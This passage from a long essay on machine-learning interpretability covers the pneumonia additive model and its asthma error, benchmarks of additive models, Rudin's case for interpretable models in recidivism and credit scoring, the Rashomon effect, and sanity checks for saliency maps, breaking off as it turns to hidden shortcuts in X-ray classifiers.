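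A doctor can read each single-feature term as a plot, with the feature along the bottom and the change in risk up the side. The score for age is about −0.27 for patients under 50 and about +0.35 for patients aged 86. If the other terms are zero and the baseline risk is 10%, those scores give risks of about 8% and 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 point, which would raise a 10% risk to 23% or more. The pair terms are heat maps, and the one for age and cancer shows that cancer raises risk most in the youngest patients.

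The dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. The features come from the patients' medical histories, physical examinations, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. Caruana and colleagues trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also ran the comparison on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 195,901 training patients and 3,956 features.

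| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA²M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The differences on pneumonia are small, and the test set probably contained fewer than 500 deaths, so the exact order is uncertain. But there is no sign that the readable models were less accurate. The table omits the 1990s neural network, whose lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression would put it near 0.86. A conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, describes the additive model as equally accurate. On this dataset, considering all models instead of only readable ones would have gained the hospital almost no accuracy, although the project could not have known that in the 1990s.

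The asthma plot showed the old error at once. Suppose the term adds −0.4 (an invented figure) to the log-odds for asthma patients, and one patient's other terms add up to a 10% risk. The model then predicts 6.9%. Setting the term to zero changes the prediction to 10%, and redrawing it to +0.4 changes it to 14.2%. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not raise or lower predictions overall.

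The plots also revealed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the dataset contained no heart rates in that range. Whoever recorded the data had entered normal values as 0.

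### What attribution would have shown on the network

LIME and SHAP did not exist in the 1990s. If the project could have computed SHAP values for its network, the asthma feature would probably have had a negative score for most asthma patients. For a patient without asthma, the score would have been close to zero and easy to ignore. A doctor who checked a handful of explanations might therefore have missed the problem, but one who plotted the asthma scores of all 14,199 patients would probably have seen it.

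So using a network would not necessarily have hidden this particular error. Knowing when to stop looking for errors is harder. The 56 plots of the GA²M are the entire model, so a doctor who has checked them all has seen every effect it contains. A network can combine any number of features. It might lower its risk estimate for asthma only in patients who also have a high respiration rate and a normal temperature, and an average over patients could hide that. With 46 features, there are 15,180 possible combinations of three.

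That advantage shrinks as models grow. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to examine carefully, so Caruana and colleagues sorted them by how much each one raised a particular patient's predicted risk. For one patient with a 93% predicted risk, the top terms were counts of previous hospital stays, including 19 in the past year. This is a local explanation much like a list of SHAP values, except that the scores are the actual terms of the calculation. As with SHAP values, an error that affects only certain patients will appear only if someone looks at those patients.

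Attribution also gives no direct way to remove an error, since editing the attribution doesn't change the network. The repairs Caruana and colleagues list for the network all change the training data. Developers could leave out the asthma patients, delete the asthma feature, or record every asthma patient as having died, though this last option would confuse intensive care with death.

The hospital could also use a cruder fix and enter "no asthma" for every patient before running the network. For a yes-or-no feature, this does much the same as setting an additive term to zero, and it works on any model. It would not help with a suspicious jump in the age curve, which an editor of the GA²M can redraw.

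### Editing a term when features are correlated

Removing the asthma term may leave part of the error in the model. Wheezing and chronic lung disease are also features in the data, and both are probably more common among people with asthma. If intensive care saved asthma patients, training may have spread the apparent reduction in risk over several terms. Suppose it gave asthma −0.25 and wheezing −0.15. For a patient with both, setting the asthma term to zero would still leave the −0.15 from wheezing.

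Deleting the asthma feature and retraining could be worse than editing the finished model. Training would still favor predicting that asthma patients survive, so the wheezing term might fall from −0.15 to −0.3 to make up for the missing information. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that adding or removing features and retraining would change the curves for the remaining features. Editing a finished model keeps the other terms fixed, so the error can't shift into them, though any part of it already there remains.

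*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents a tool for editing additive models and tries it on the same pneumonia data. Its users smoothed out a sudden rise in risk between ages 81 and 87 and removed the effect of asthma. When an editor selects part of a curve, the tool lists the features most correlated with the patients affected. For one age range, gender was near the top of the list, so the edit might affect men and women differently.

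Setting the asthma effect to zero gives asthma patients an average risk, other things being equal. That is safer than a low risk, but Caruana and colleagues say that asthma patients' risk without hospital care is much higher than average. The editor has to rely on medical knowledge to choose a better value and to judge the edit. Too few asthma patients went without intensive treatment to estimate the right value from the data. The test set contains the same pattern as the training data, so the corrected model may well score slightly lower on it even if the edit is an improvement.

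### What a faithful explanation leaves open

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, turn this dependence on outside knowledge into a general argument. Scientists often train an accurate model, compute a faithful explanation of it, and treat the result as a discovery about the world. Oh and Jin argue that the inference fails however good the model and the explanation are:

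1. Reliability compares the model's predictions with what actually happened.
2. Faithfulness compares the explanation with the model.
3. Neither comparison looks at how the phenomenon works, meaning its causes and mechanisms.
4. Two models can therefore do equally well on both, although only one of them works the way the phenomenon does.
5. So passing both tests does not justify a claim about causes or mechanisms.

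The asthma term fits the argument closely. It is perfectly faithful because it is part of the model, and the model predicts deaths in the test set well. But it would be wrong to conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia. Although Oh and Jin write about opaque models, the same gap appears here in a model that anyone can read. The interpretable design only made the false claim easier to notice.

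More data of the same kind would not have helped either. Oh and Jin describe a misleading feature that predicts the outcome in every population researchers can test. If every hospital sends asthma patients to intensive care, a model that treats asthma as protective will pass validation at all of them. To expose the error, the validation data would need to include asthma patients who received ordinary care for pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change or randomize patients' care just to get better data. Researchers could look for a hospital with a different admission policy, but they would first have to suspect the role of intensive care.

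Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation could describe the world if developers built causal knowledge into the model, so that its parts had to match those of the phenomenon. But the explanation would then only repeat the knowledge the developers had put in. The additive form does not build in such knowledge. Caruana and colleagues chose it because people can read it and it predicts well, and nobody supposes that illness works by adding up 56 separate effects.

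The best defence of explanations is that they can supply hypotheses. Oh and Jin accept this use if researchers can compare the hypothesis with existing theory or test it on the phenomenon. The pneumonia model produced several hypotheses. For example, it associated chest pain with lower risk, possibly because patients with chest pain get treatment sooner, which hospital records could confirm or refute. Caruana and colleagues left open whether a small jump in risk around age 67 reflected retirement and a change of insurance or arose by chance in the data.

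The argument is convincing, but it is a weaker objection to explanations used to check a model than to those used for scientific discovery. The doctor who finds the asthma term needs an accurate account of what the model does, so that she can compare it with what she already knows, but she doesn't need the model to show how pneumonia kills. Whether the term is an error also depends on how the model is used. A hospital forecasting deaths under its current policy should keep the term, because asthma patients there do die less often.

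### How accurate additive models are now

The pneumonia result dates from 2015, and both additive models and their competitors have changed since. The usual modern version of the GA²M is the explainable boosting machine (EBM). *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks it against other methods on 51 datasets, selected by hand from 1,053. Each method receives an Elo rating based on how often it beats the others. A lead of 400 points means an expected win on 91% of datasets, and the rating of a random forest with default settings is fixed at 1,000.

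*TabAbax* (2026), a report on a newer model, gives the TabArena ratings as of October 2026. The figures below are for tuned versions that average several settings, except Kumo-Tabular, which ran with its defaults.

| Method | June 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated method | 1,569 (RealMLP) | 1,957 (Kumo-Tabular) |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,532 | 1,411 |
| EBM | 1,292 | 1,254 |
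| Linear models | 919 | 988 |

In June 2025, the ratings implied that the best method would beat the EBM on about 83% of datasets. By October 2026, that figure was 98%, and the EBM ranked 58th of 99 entries, though many entries were versions of the same model. The new leaders are mostly tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on large numbers of other tables. On this benchmark, then, being free to choose any model has become considerably more advantageous.

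Elo counts wins but ignores their size, so TabArena also reports how much lower the best method's error is than each method's on each dataset. On the 38 classification datasets in October 2026, the best method's error was on average 22% lower than the EBM's and 19% lower than LightGBM's. If the pneumonia data were typical, a 22% reduction in error would raise the GA²M's AUC from 0.858 to about 0.89. That could matter in a hospital, but nobody has shown that a gain of this size is possible for those patients.

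The EBM's position also depends on the task and on how much developers tune the models. With default settings, it scores about the same as LightGBM (1,192 against 1,184). When both are tuned, it trails LightGBM by 114 points on classification tasks, such as predicting deaths or loan defaults, and by 365 points on predicting quantities. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on data dominated by interactions among many features, which curves for single features and terms for pairs cannot represent.

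Additive models did better in other comparisons. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed published comparisons on real tabular data and found that additive models are often only modestly less accurate than neural networks, and are competitive especially on smaller datasets. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested a new additive model on 300 datasets. It ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at classification.

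They also tested it on regions of the data left out of training. On 18 of 22 datasets, its accuracy fell less than LightGBM's, although two datasets account for more than half of the total advantage. This kind of robustness would not have protected the asthma patients, because the experiment assumes that the relation between features and outcomes stays the same, and a hospital that starts sending asthma patients home changes that relation.

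On BeyondArena, a broader benchmark that *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced in June, tuned traditional methods still beat the foundation models on large datasets and on grouped data, such as repeated records from the same patients. The BeyondArena rankings in *TabAbax* do not include an EBM, so it is unclear how one would rank on such data.

Additive models also differ in how easy they are to interpret, as well as in accuracy. The model that Dimitriadis and colleagues tested has a term for every pair of features, so on the pneumonia data a doctor would have 1,035 heat maps to read instead of 10. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that even an EBM's heat maps are often too irregular to interpret or compare with expert knowledge. He proposes restricting each one to a single smooth hill. On six benchmarks, this simpler model was about as accurate as a standard GAM and nearly as accurate as a GA²M.

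## Recidivism and credit scores: when a simple model predicts as well

The pneumonia researchers lost almost no accuracy by choosing a model that doctors could read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that this is common. She objects to building an opaque model for decisions about bail, loans or treatment and then explaining it with a second model. She wants developers to look for a readable model instead, and reports that she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box.

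Rudin uses "black box" both for a function too complicated for anyone to understand and for one that its owner keeps secret. Her main examples are a secret score used in American courts and a competition to predict loan defaults.

### COMPAS and a list of three rules

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Courts across the United States use it in bail and parole decisions. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), collects 137 variables through a questionnaire, combines them into subscales such as "criminal involvement" and "substance abuse", and converts the total into a score from 1 to 10. Some questions are about money, or whether a parent ever went to prison. Experts designed the formula by hand, and the company does not publish it.

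Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested whether a model that anybody can read would predict as well. They used records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had published. The task was to predict who would face a new charge within two years. Their algorithm, CORELS, produced this list:

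1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.005, an extra rule has to correct at least 0.5% of the training cases, or about 31 people. Choosing three conditions in order from the 122 available gives almost 1.8 million lists. CORELS shortens the search by discarding all lists that begin with a given sequence of rules once it can prove that none of them would beat the best list found so far. When no candidates remain, it has proved that this list is the best possible on the training data.

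Angelino and colleagues trained on nine-tenths of the records, tested on the rest, and repeated this ten times. The resulting rule lists, which differed slightly in their age bands, were right 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. The difference is about 35 people, too few to rank the two. The comparison also favoured CORELS a little, because it was trained on Broward County's own records and because the researchers reduced COMPAS's ten levels to yes or no. But random forests trained on the same records did no better than the rule lists. All these methods were wrong for about one person in three, and the limit seems to lie in the data.

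A short list also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain an error, compared with 3% of forms that record only age, sex and prior offences. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, describe a prisoner who was refused parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake but could not show that it had changed his score. But Angelino and colleagues note that officials have also miscalculated a simpler score, which was fully public and had only nine factors.

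### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran the first public competition in explainable machine learning. It released anonymous records of about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for home equity lines of credit. Entrants used 23 features from credit-bureau files to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. About half did. FICO also asked for explanations of the whole model and of individual predictions, and it required that the predicted risk only rise or only fall as certain features increased.

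According to Rudin, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, because they did not expect a readable model to be accurate enough. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, make the milder claim that the guidelines did not necessarily call for a readable model. Their team, which included Rudin, submitted one anyway and won FICO's Recognition Award.

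Their model sorts the 23 features into ten subscales, such as delinquency and length of credit history. Each feature earns points, and each subscale k turns its points into its own estimate of the probability of default:

rₖ(x) = σ(bₖ + Σ fₚ(xₚ))

The sum runs over the features in the subscale, bₖ is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability, as in logistic regression. The ten estimates are then combined in the same way:

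r(x) = σ(b + Σ αₖ rₖ(x))

Each fₚ is a step function, so a reader can look up the points in a short table. For example, an applicant whose summary score from the credit bureau is below 64 gets 1.799 points of risk, and one with a score of 81 or more gets −1.094. Because no αₖ is negative, a higher risk on one subscale never lowers the final estimate.

In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared their model with the usual alternatives over ten splits of the data. They trained the alternatives both on the original features and on the stepped, yes-or-no features they had made for their model.

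| Model | Accuracy, stepped features | Accuracy, original features |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | – |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 73.2% | 70.9% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Two-layer neural network | 73.1% | 68.4% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 67.4% |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 67.9% |

With the stepped features, accuracy varied by about two points from split to split, so the top four models are effectively tied. How the features were prepared mattered more than the model class, since the stepped versions improved every alternative by about two to five points. One likely reason is that the original data record missing values as −7, −8 or −9, which a network may treat as ordinary quantities.

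Rudin found something similar when she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset, but her team could read the models, which helped them find and correct faults in the data. She argues that in such projects interpretability leads to better accuracy, the reverse of the usual trade-off.

### Does every explanation have to be wrong?

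Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong". She uses "explanation" to mean a surrogate, a separate model g that imitates the black box f. If g matched f on every input, the lender could replace f with g. Otherwise, g misdescribes f on at least one input. An explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and she concludes that people can then trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

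This is a good argument against a surrogate meant to stand in for the whole model, but a weaker one against a statement about a single decision. "With no late payments, you would have received the loan" can be exactly true of a neural network, and one query can check it, even though it leaves out nearly everything else about the network.

Rudin accepts something close to this in an appendix. She imagines a model with hundreds of separate grounds for refusing a loan, one of which is a recent delinquency together with a high percentage of delinquent accounts. An applicant who meets that condition needs to be told only about it, so the explanation is short and exact. Chen and colleagues similarly explained one FICO applicant's prediction by reporting that their model predicted high risk for all 700 people with a bureau score below 63 and a revolving-credit burden above 73. They call this a "summary-explanation"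 because it does not reproduce the calculation. But the method for finding these rules is model-agnostic, so a lender could also apply it to a neural network.

The 90% figure is also less serious than it seems, because the lender has both models. It can check whether they agree about a particular applicant and withhold the explanation if they don't.

True but partial explanations can still be unhelpful. Chen and colleagues give the example of a credit agency that praises a customer for using little of their available credit and also warns that having fewer than five accounts looks risky. Both messages may be true of the score, but the customer can't tell whether to open another account. Rudin raises a related problem with telling applicants what change would reverse a decision. The lender doesn't know which change would be easiest for each applicant. One might find it easier to pay off $5,000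 of debt, and another to get a better-paid job.

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) accepts an imperfect explanation if it is close enough to the true one and helps a model predict well. Applying this definition requires a true explanation to compare with, which an auditor examining a neural network usually does not have.

### The dispute over race in COMPAS

Rudin thinks a more important problem is that an explanation model can match a black box's outputs while using different features. Her example is ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to the scores, using inputs that included race, age, sex and criminal history. Race received a large weight, and ProPublica concluded that black defendants got higher scores than white defendants of the same age and record.

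In effect, ProPublica had built a surrogate and treated its weights as facts about COMPAS. Rudin, Wang and Coker tried to find out how COMPAS uses age. Its documentation describes a weighted sum in which only age and age at first arrest can lower the score. If that were right, the lowest scores at each age should fall along a straight line. In the Broward County data, however, the decline slows with age. The lowest scores drop by 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and 0.021 a year after that.

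A straight line fitted to such a curve underestimates the scores of the youngest defendants. Black defendants in the county were younger on average, so a linear regression can compensate by giving weight to race. Rudin, Wang and Coker subtracted their estimated age curve and tried to predict the rest of the score from the other features. With boosted trees, the typical error was 0.506 with race included and 0.520 without it. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

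This reconstruction is plausible but unconfirmed, and the researchers acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify it. They had none of the 12 questionnaire items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. Including race also improved the predictions slightly with every method they tried. They showed that ProPublica's regression did not establish its conclusion, but they did not show that the conclusion is false.

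ProPublica also found, without relying on a surrogate, that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled black defendants risky more often than white ones. The CORELS lists have the same imbalance, although they do not use race. Angelino and colleagues suggest that the records may explain it, since black defendants in the data were younger and had 4.4 crimes on average, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. They argue that fairness is much easier to debate when everyone can see the rules, but they do not claim that the lists are fair.

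The COMPAS case is a stronger argument against secrecy than against post-hoc explanation. If outsiders could submit invented questionnaires, they could trace the age curve directly by changing the age and keeping every other answer fixed, which is itself a post-hoc method. Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably count as an interpretable model if the company published it. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) also emphasises that secrecy makes it hard to check that a score used the correct inputs and may violate defendants' right to due process.

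### Why an accurate model is often a simple one

Rudin's explanation for why simple models do so well starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman. In 2001 he pointed out that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of the same murder. For a model class F, a loss L and a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

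R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

where f* is the best model in the class. Some researchers set the tolerance as a fraction of the best loss, as *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) does. Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can read.

Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose debt ratio is above some threshold, and applicants' debt ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The full model class contains every possible threshold. The simple class contains only 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, which a clerk can remember. Suppose also that the best threshold is 0.437 and the tolerance is two percentage points of error.

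If everyone above 0.437 defaults and nobody below it does, moving the threshold by 0.01 adds a full point of error. The Rashomon set runs from 0.417 to 0.457 and contains no simple threshold. If instead two-thirds of the people above 0.437 default, and one-third of those below, moving the threshold by 0.01 adds only a third of a point, because it also corrects the lender's existing errors about a third of the people affected. The Rashomon set now runs from 0.377 to 0.497, which includes 0.4. This range is wider than the gaps between simple thresholds, so it would contain one wherever the best threshold was.

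Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe the general version in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. If every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ of it, and the Rashomon set contains a ball of radius δ, then the simple model nearest the centre of that ball is also in the set. A set that contains four separate balls of this size therefore contains at least four simple models. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) developed this theory as a way to prove that such models exist before searching for them.

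A simple model also seems to predict about as well as a complex one on the FICO data. In a 2024 paper, Rudin and colleagues present a decision tree with only seven leaves that is right about 72% of the time, close to the accuracy of the best black boxes. An algorithm found the tree in 8.1 seconds.

The argument depends on simple models predicting about as well as complex ones, which may not hold for tasks such as recognising photographs. It also depends on how much extra error is tolerated. In the threshold example, rounding to 0.4 raises the error by 1.2 percentage points, or about 600 extra mistakes among 50,000 applicants, so a lender might not regard the two models as equally good.

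In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) states more explicitly where her claim applies. Predicting recidivism or loan default is a noisy problem because two people with identical records can have different outcomes. Noise makes it easier to overfit, so developers have to use a simpler model class, and a larger share of the models in it perform about equally well. Deciding whether a photograph contains a chair involves almost no noise, and she accepts that very complex neural networks dominate in vision and language.

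This qualification may also limit how widely the FICO result applies. The applicants came from a group already considered likely to default, and Rudin and colleagues see the success of simple models on such a hard dataset as a promising sign for other problems. But according to her theory, simple models should do best where outcomes are hardest to predict, so a lender with more predictable customers might see a larger gap between simple and complex models.

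Rudin also writes that complex networks have made no progress on many noisy problems and cannot make any. In TabArena's October 2026 results, neural networks had moved well ahead of additive models. This is hard to reconcile with a general version of her claim, though some of the datasets may contain little noise.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

A large Rashomon set also makes explanations less stable. Rudin and colleagues took several accurate models of the FICO data, shuffled one feature at a time among the applicants, and measured how much each model's loss rose. A larger rise means the model relies more on that feature.

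| Model | Accuracy | Bureau risk score | Recent credit inquiries | Revolving-credit burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | +18% | +1% | +3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | +15% | +1% | +12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | +2% | +2% | +23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | +1% | +8% | 0% |

A lender using the logistic regression could truthfully say that revolving-credit burden matters a great deal, but the same statement would be false if the lender had chosen the additive model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, and another training run could have produced a different one. An applicant who pays off a credit card on the lender's advice might find that card debt barely affects the score from next year's model.

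This is also a problem for interpretable models, since the two readable models in the table disagree with each other. Rudin sees an advantage in having many equally accurate models, because experts can choose one that makes sense to them or treats groups more fairly. Software can now list every good sparse decision tree for some datasets, including 1,365 for the Broward County records.

But a lender could use the same freedom to pick whichever model gives the most convenient reasons. Bordt and Raidl (2022) similarly argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations are too ambiguous to rely on when the people giving and receiving them have opposing interests.

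How much the instability matters depends on the question. A faithful account of the lender's model explains why it refused the applicant, even if the model is partly an accident of training. An economist who wants to know what causes defaults needs more than one model. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) proposes studying a feature's importance across an entire class of good models. Rudin, Wang and Coker mention an analysis that did this for COMPAS by finding the accurate imitations that relied on race the most and the least.

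Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) studied where this variation comes from in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained pools of 100 neural networks that differed in only one random factor, such as their starting weights or the order of the training data. For pairs of networks that gave an input the same label, they compared the features that four attribution methods ranked highest. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally produced the least agreement between these features. It also often produced smaller Rashomon sets, meaning fewer good models, so the number of good models doesn't reliably indicate how much their explanations differ.

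Such differences can reveal something about the models. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) studied decision-making policies that behaved identically in their original environment but had different feature attributions. Their behavior diverged when the researchers changed the conditions. Similarly, two networks that approve the same loan applicants today may disagree after a recession, and differences in their explanations might give the lender some warning.

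### The effort of finding a simple model

Rudin's claim that accuracy and interpretability rarely conflict is about structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of late payments, and most of her evidence comes from data of this kind. She also describes a computer vision network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images, and reports that it is about as accurate as the networks it was derived from.

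Even there, somebody has to find the readable model. Rudin acknowledges that this can take considerable computation and expertise, and that many organisations have no analysts trained to do it. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand. The computation is now much easier for small tables, and the FICO tree took only 8.1 seconds, but experts still have to prepare the features and decide what counts as readable. Rudin thinks the effort is worthwhile when a flawed model could do serious harm.

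Companies may also have little reason to build interpretable models. A firm that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers could do the calculation themselves, and Rudin sees policy as the only solution. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her milder proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. That seems easier to defend, because it would show how much accuracy an interpretable model loses in each case without assuming that it loses none.

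Neither proposal is much help to a bank that already depends on a vendor's model. The FICO result suggests that a readable replacement may be possible, but the bank needs post-hoc explanations until it has one.

### Oh's defence of post-hoc explanation

Some critics go further than Rudin. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) summarises their view that any match between an explanation and a black box's reasoning is coincidental. This view is too strong, because LIME reliably picked out the important words in the small models that Ribeiro and colleagues used to test it.

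*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that post-hoc explanations can produce scientific knowledge even though they are approximate. A model approximates a natural phenomenon, and a post-hoc explanation approximates the model. Scientists mainly care about what the explanation reveals about the phenomenon. Oh argues that understanding comes from combining the model's behaviour and its explanation with expert knowledge and new tests, which he calls "mediated understanding". He also proposes "bounded factivity", the idea that an explanation can be true within limits that its users state openly. Physicists and biologists already learn from models that deliberately simplify the world.

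His main example is a study of pancreatic tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Researchers trained networks on tissue images and used several explanation methods to see what the networks relied on. The best model relied more on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures than on the insulin-producing beta cells that most theories of the disease emphasise. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the distance between fat cells and the clusters of hormone-producing cells. It was significantly shorter in people with diabetes, after controlling for age, sex and body mass index.

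In this case the measurements support the finding, and would do so even if the explanation of the network had been wrong. This is compatible with Oh and Jin's later argument that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest a hypothesis about the world but cannot confirm it.

Oh also replies directly to Rudin, arguing that an interpretable model is itself a simplification of the world, so anyone who accepts its imperfect fit should be willing to accept an imperfect explanation of a black box. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a post-hoc explanation of the network can also be wrong about the network itself. The lender's logistic regression may be wrong about who will repay, but its weights are exactly what produced the decision.

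Oh also limits his defence to scientific research with models that researchers can access, where they can test what an explanation suggests before relying on it, whereas Rudin writes about courts, hospitals and lenders, where a person may lose their liberty or a loan before anyone checks the explanation. Oh acknowledges that he relies on a single case study and has not turned "bounded factivity" into measurable criteria, so scientists cannot yet use his account to judge how inaccurate an explanation can be before it stops being useful.

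## Image classifiers: testing whether explanations reveal hidden shortcuts

The case for letting developers choose any type of model is much stronger for photographs than for loans. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, none of which means anything alone. A logistic regression would need a weight for each number, and most of the numbers would change if a dog in the photograph moved slightly to the left. Neural networks handle this far better, as even Rudin accepts, so developers of image classifiers have a good reason to use them and explain them afterwards.

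Explanations of an image classifier need to reveal shortcuts, such as relying on a hospital's mark on an X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. A network like that can score well in testing and fail at a hospital with different equipment.

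### Saliency maps

Let S(x) be the score that a network gives to one class, such as "dog", for the image x. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of that score:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

A gradient saliency map contains one number per input value, which measures how fast the classifier's score changes as that value changes slightly. Software usually displays the map as an image in which the most influential pixels are brightest.

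A gradient covers only tiny changes, so it can miss a pixel that matters a great deal. Suppose the score depends on one brightness value v and equals v up to 1, then stays at 1. At v = 2 the gradient is zero, yet blacking out the pixel would lower the score from 1 to 0. A refinement called Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline image x̄, often all black, to the real one:

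E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

In the example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the pixel's attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the difference between the two scores. With many pixels, the attributions add up to S(x) − S(x̄), much as SHAP values add up to the difference from their starting value.

The experiments below also use several other variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, which gives crisp outlines. Grad-CAM uses the activations of a late layer, which form a coarse grid over the image, so it highlights regions instead of single pixels.

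### Randomising the network's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a simple test of these methods. A map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. They tested Inception v3, an image network whose five best guesses include the right label for 93.9% of test photographs. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output and working back toward the input, and compared each new map with the original. They also ran the test on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

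The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM. Both methods produced almost the same maps even when every weight was random.

Randomizing the top layers scrambled the signs of the Integrated Gradients attributions almost immediately, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible. Because the method multiplies gradients by the image, the image shows through whatever the network does. For a linear model with a black baseline, the attribution is each weight times each pixel, so random weights produce a noisy copy of the photograph.

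In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks on them until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in a network trained this way. Its maps also closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a standard program that traces outlines without using a trained model. Someone who sees an outlined bird next to the label "bird" could easily mistake the outline for the network's reason for choosing that label.

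*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) replicated the main result, finding that methods which leave the gradients unmodified respond to the weights. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. On pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test because its maps looked different from those of a random network. So a method may fail partly because the test images contain little to highlight except one central object.

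Passing the test is also weak evidence that a map is accurate, because a map can depend on the weights and still misdescribe the network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to an image network designed for interpretability and found that the network's maps changed. It concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, which the test alone cannot show.

### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

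The 2022 study examined the more practical question of whether an explanation would alert an engineer that a network that reads X-rays relies on a hospital tag, if nobody had told her about the tag.

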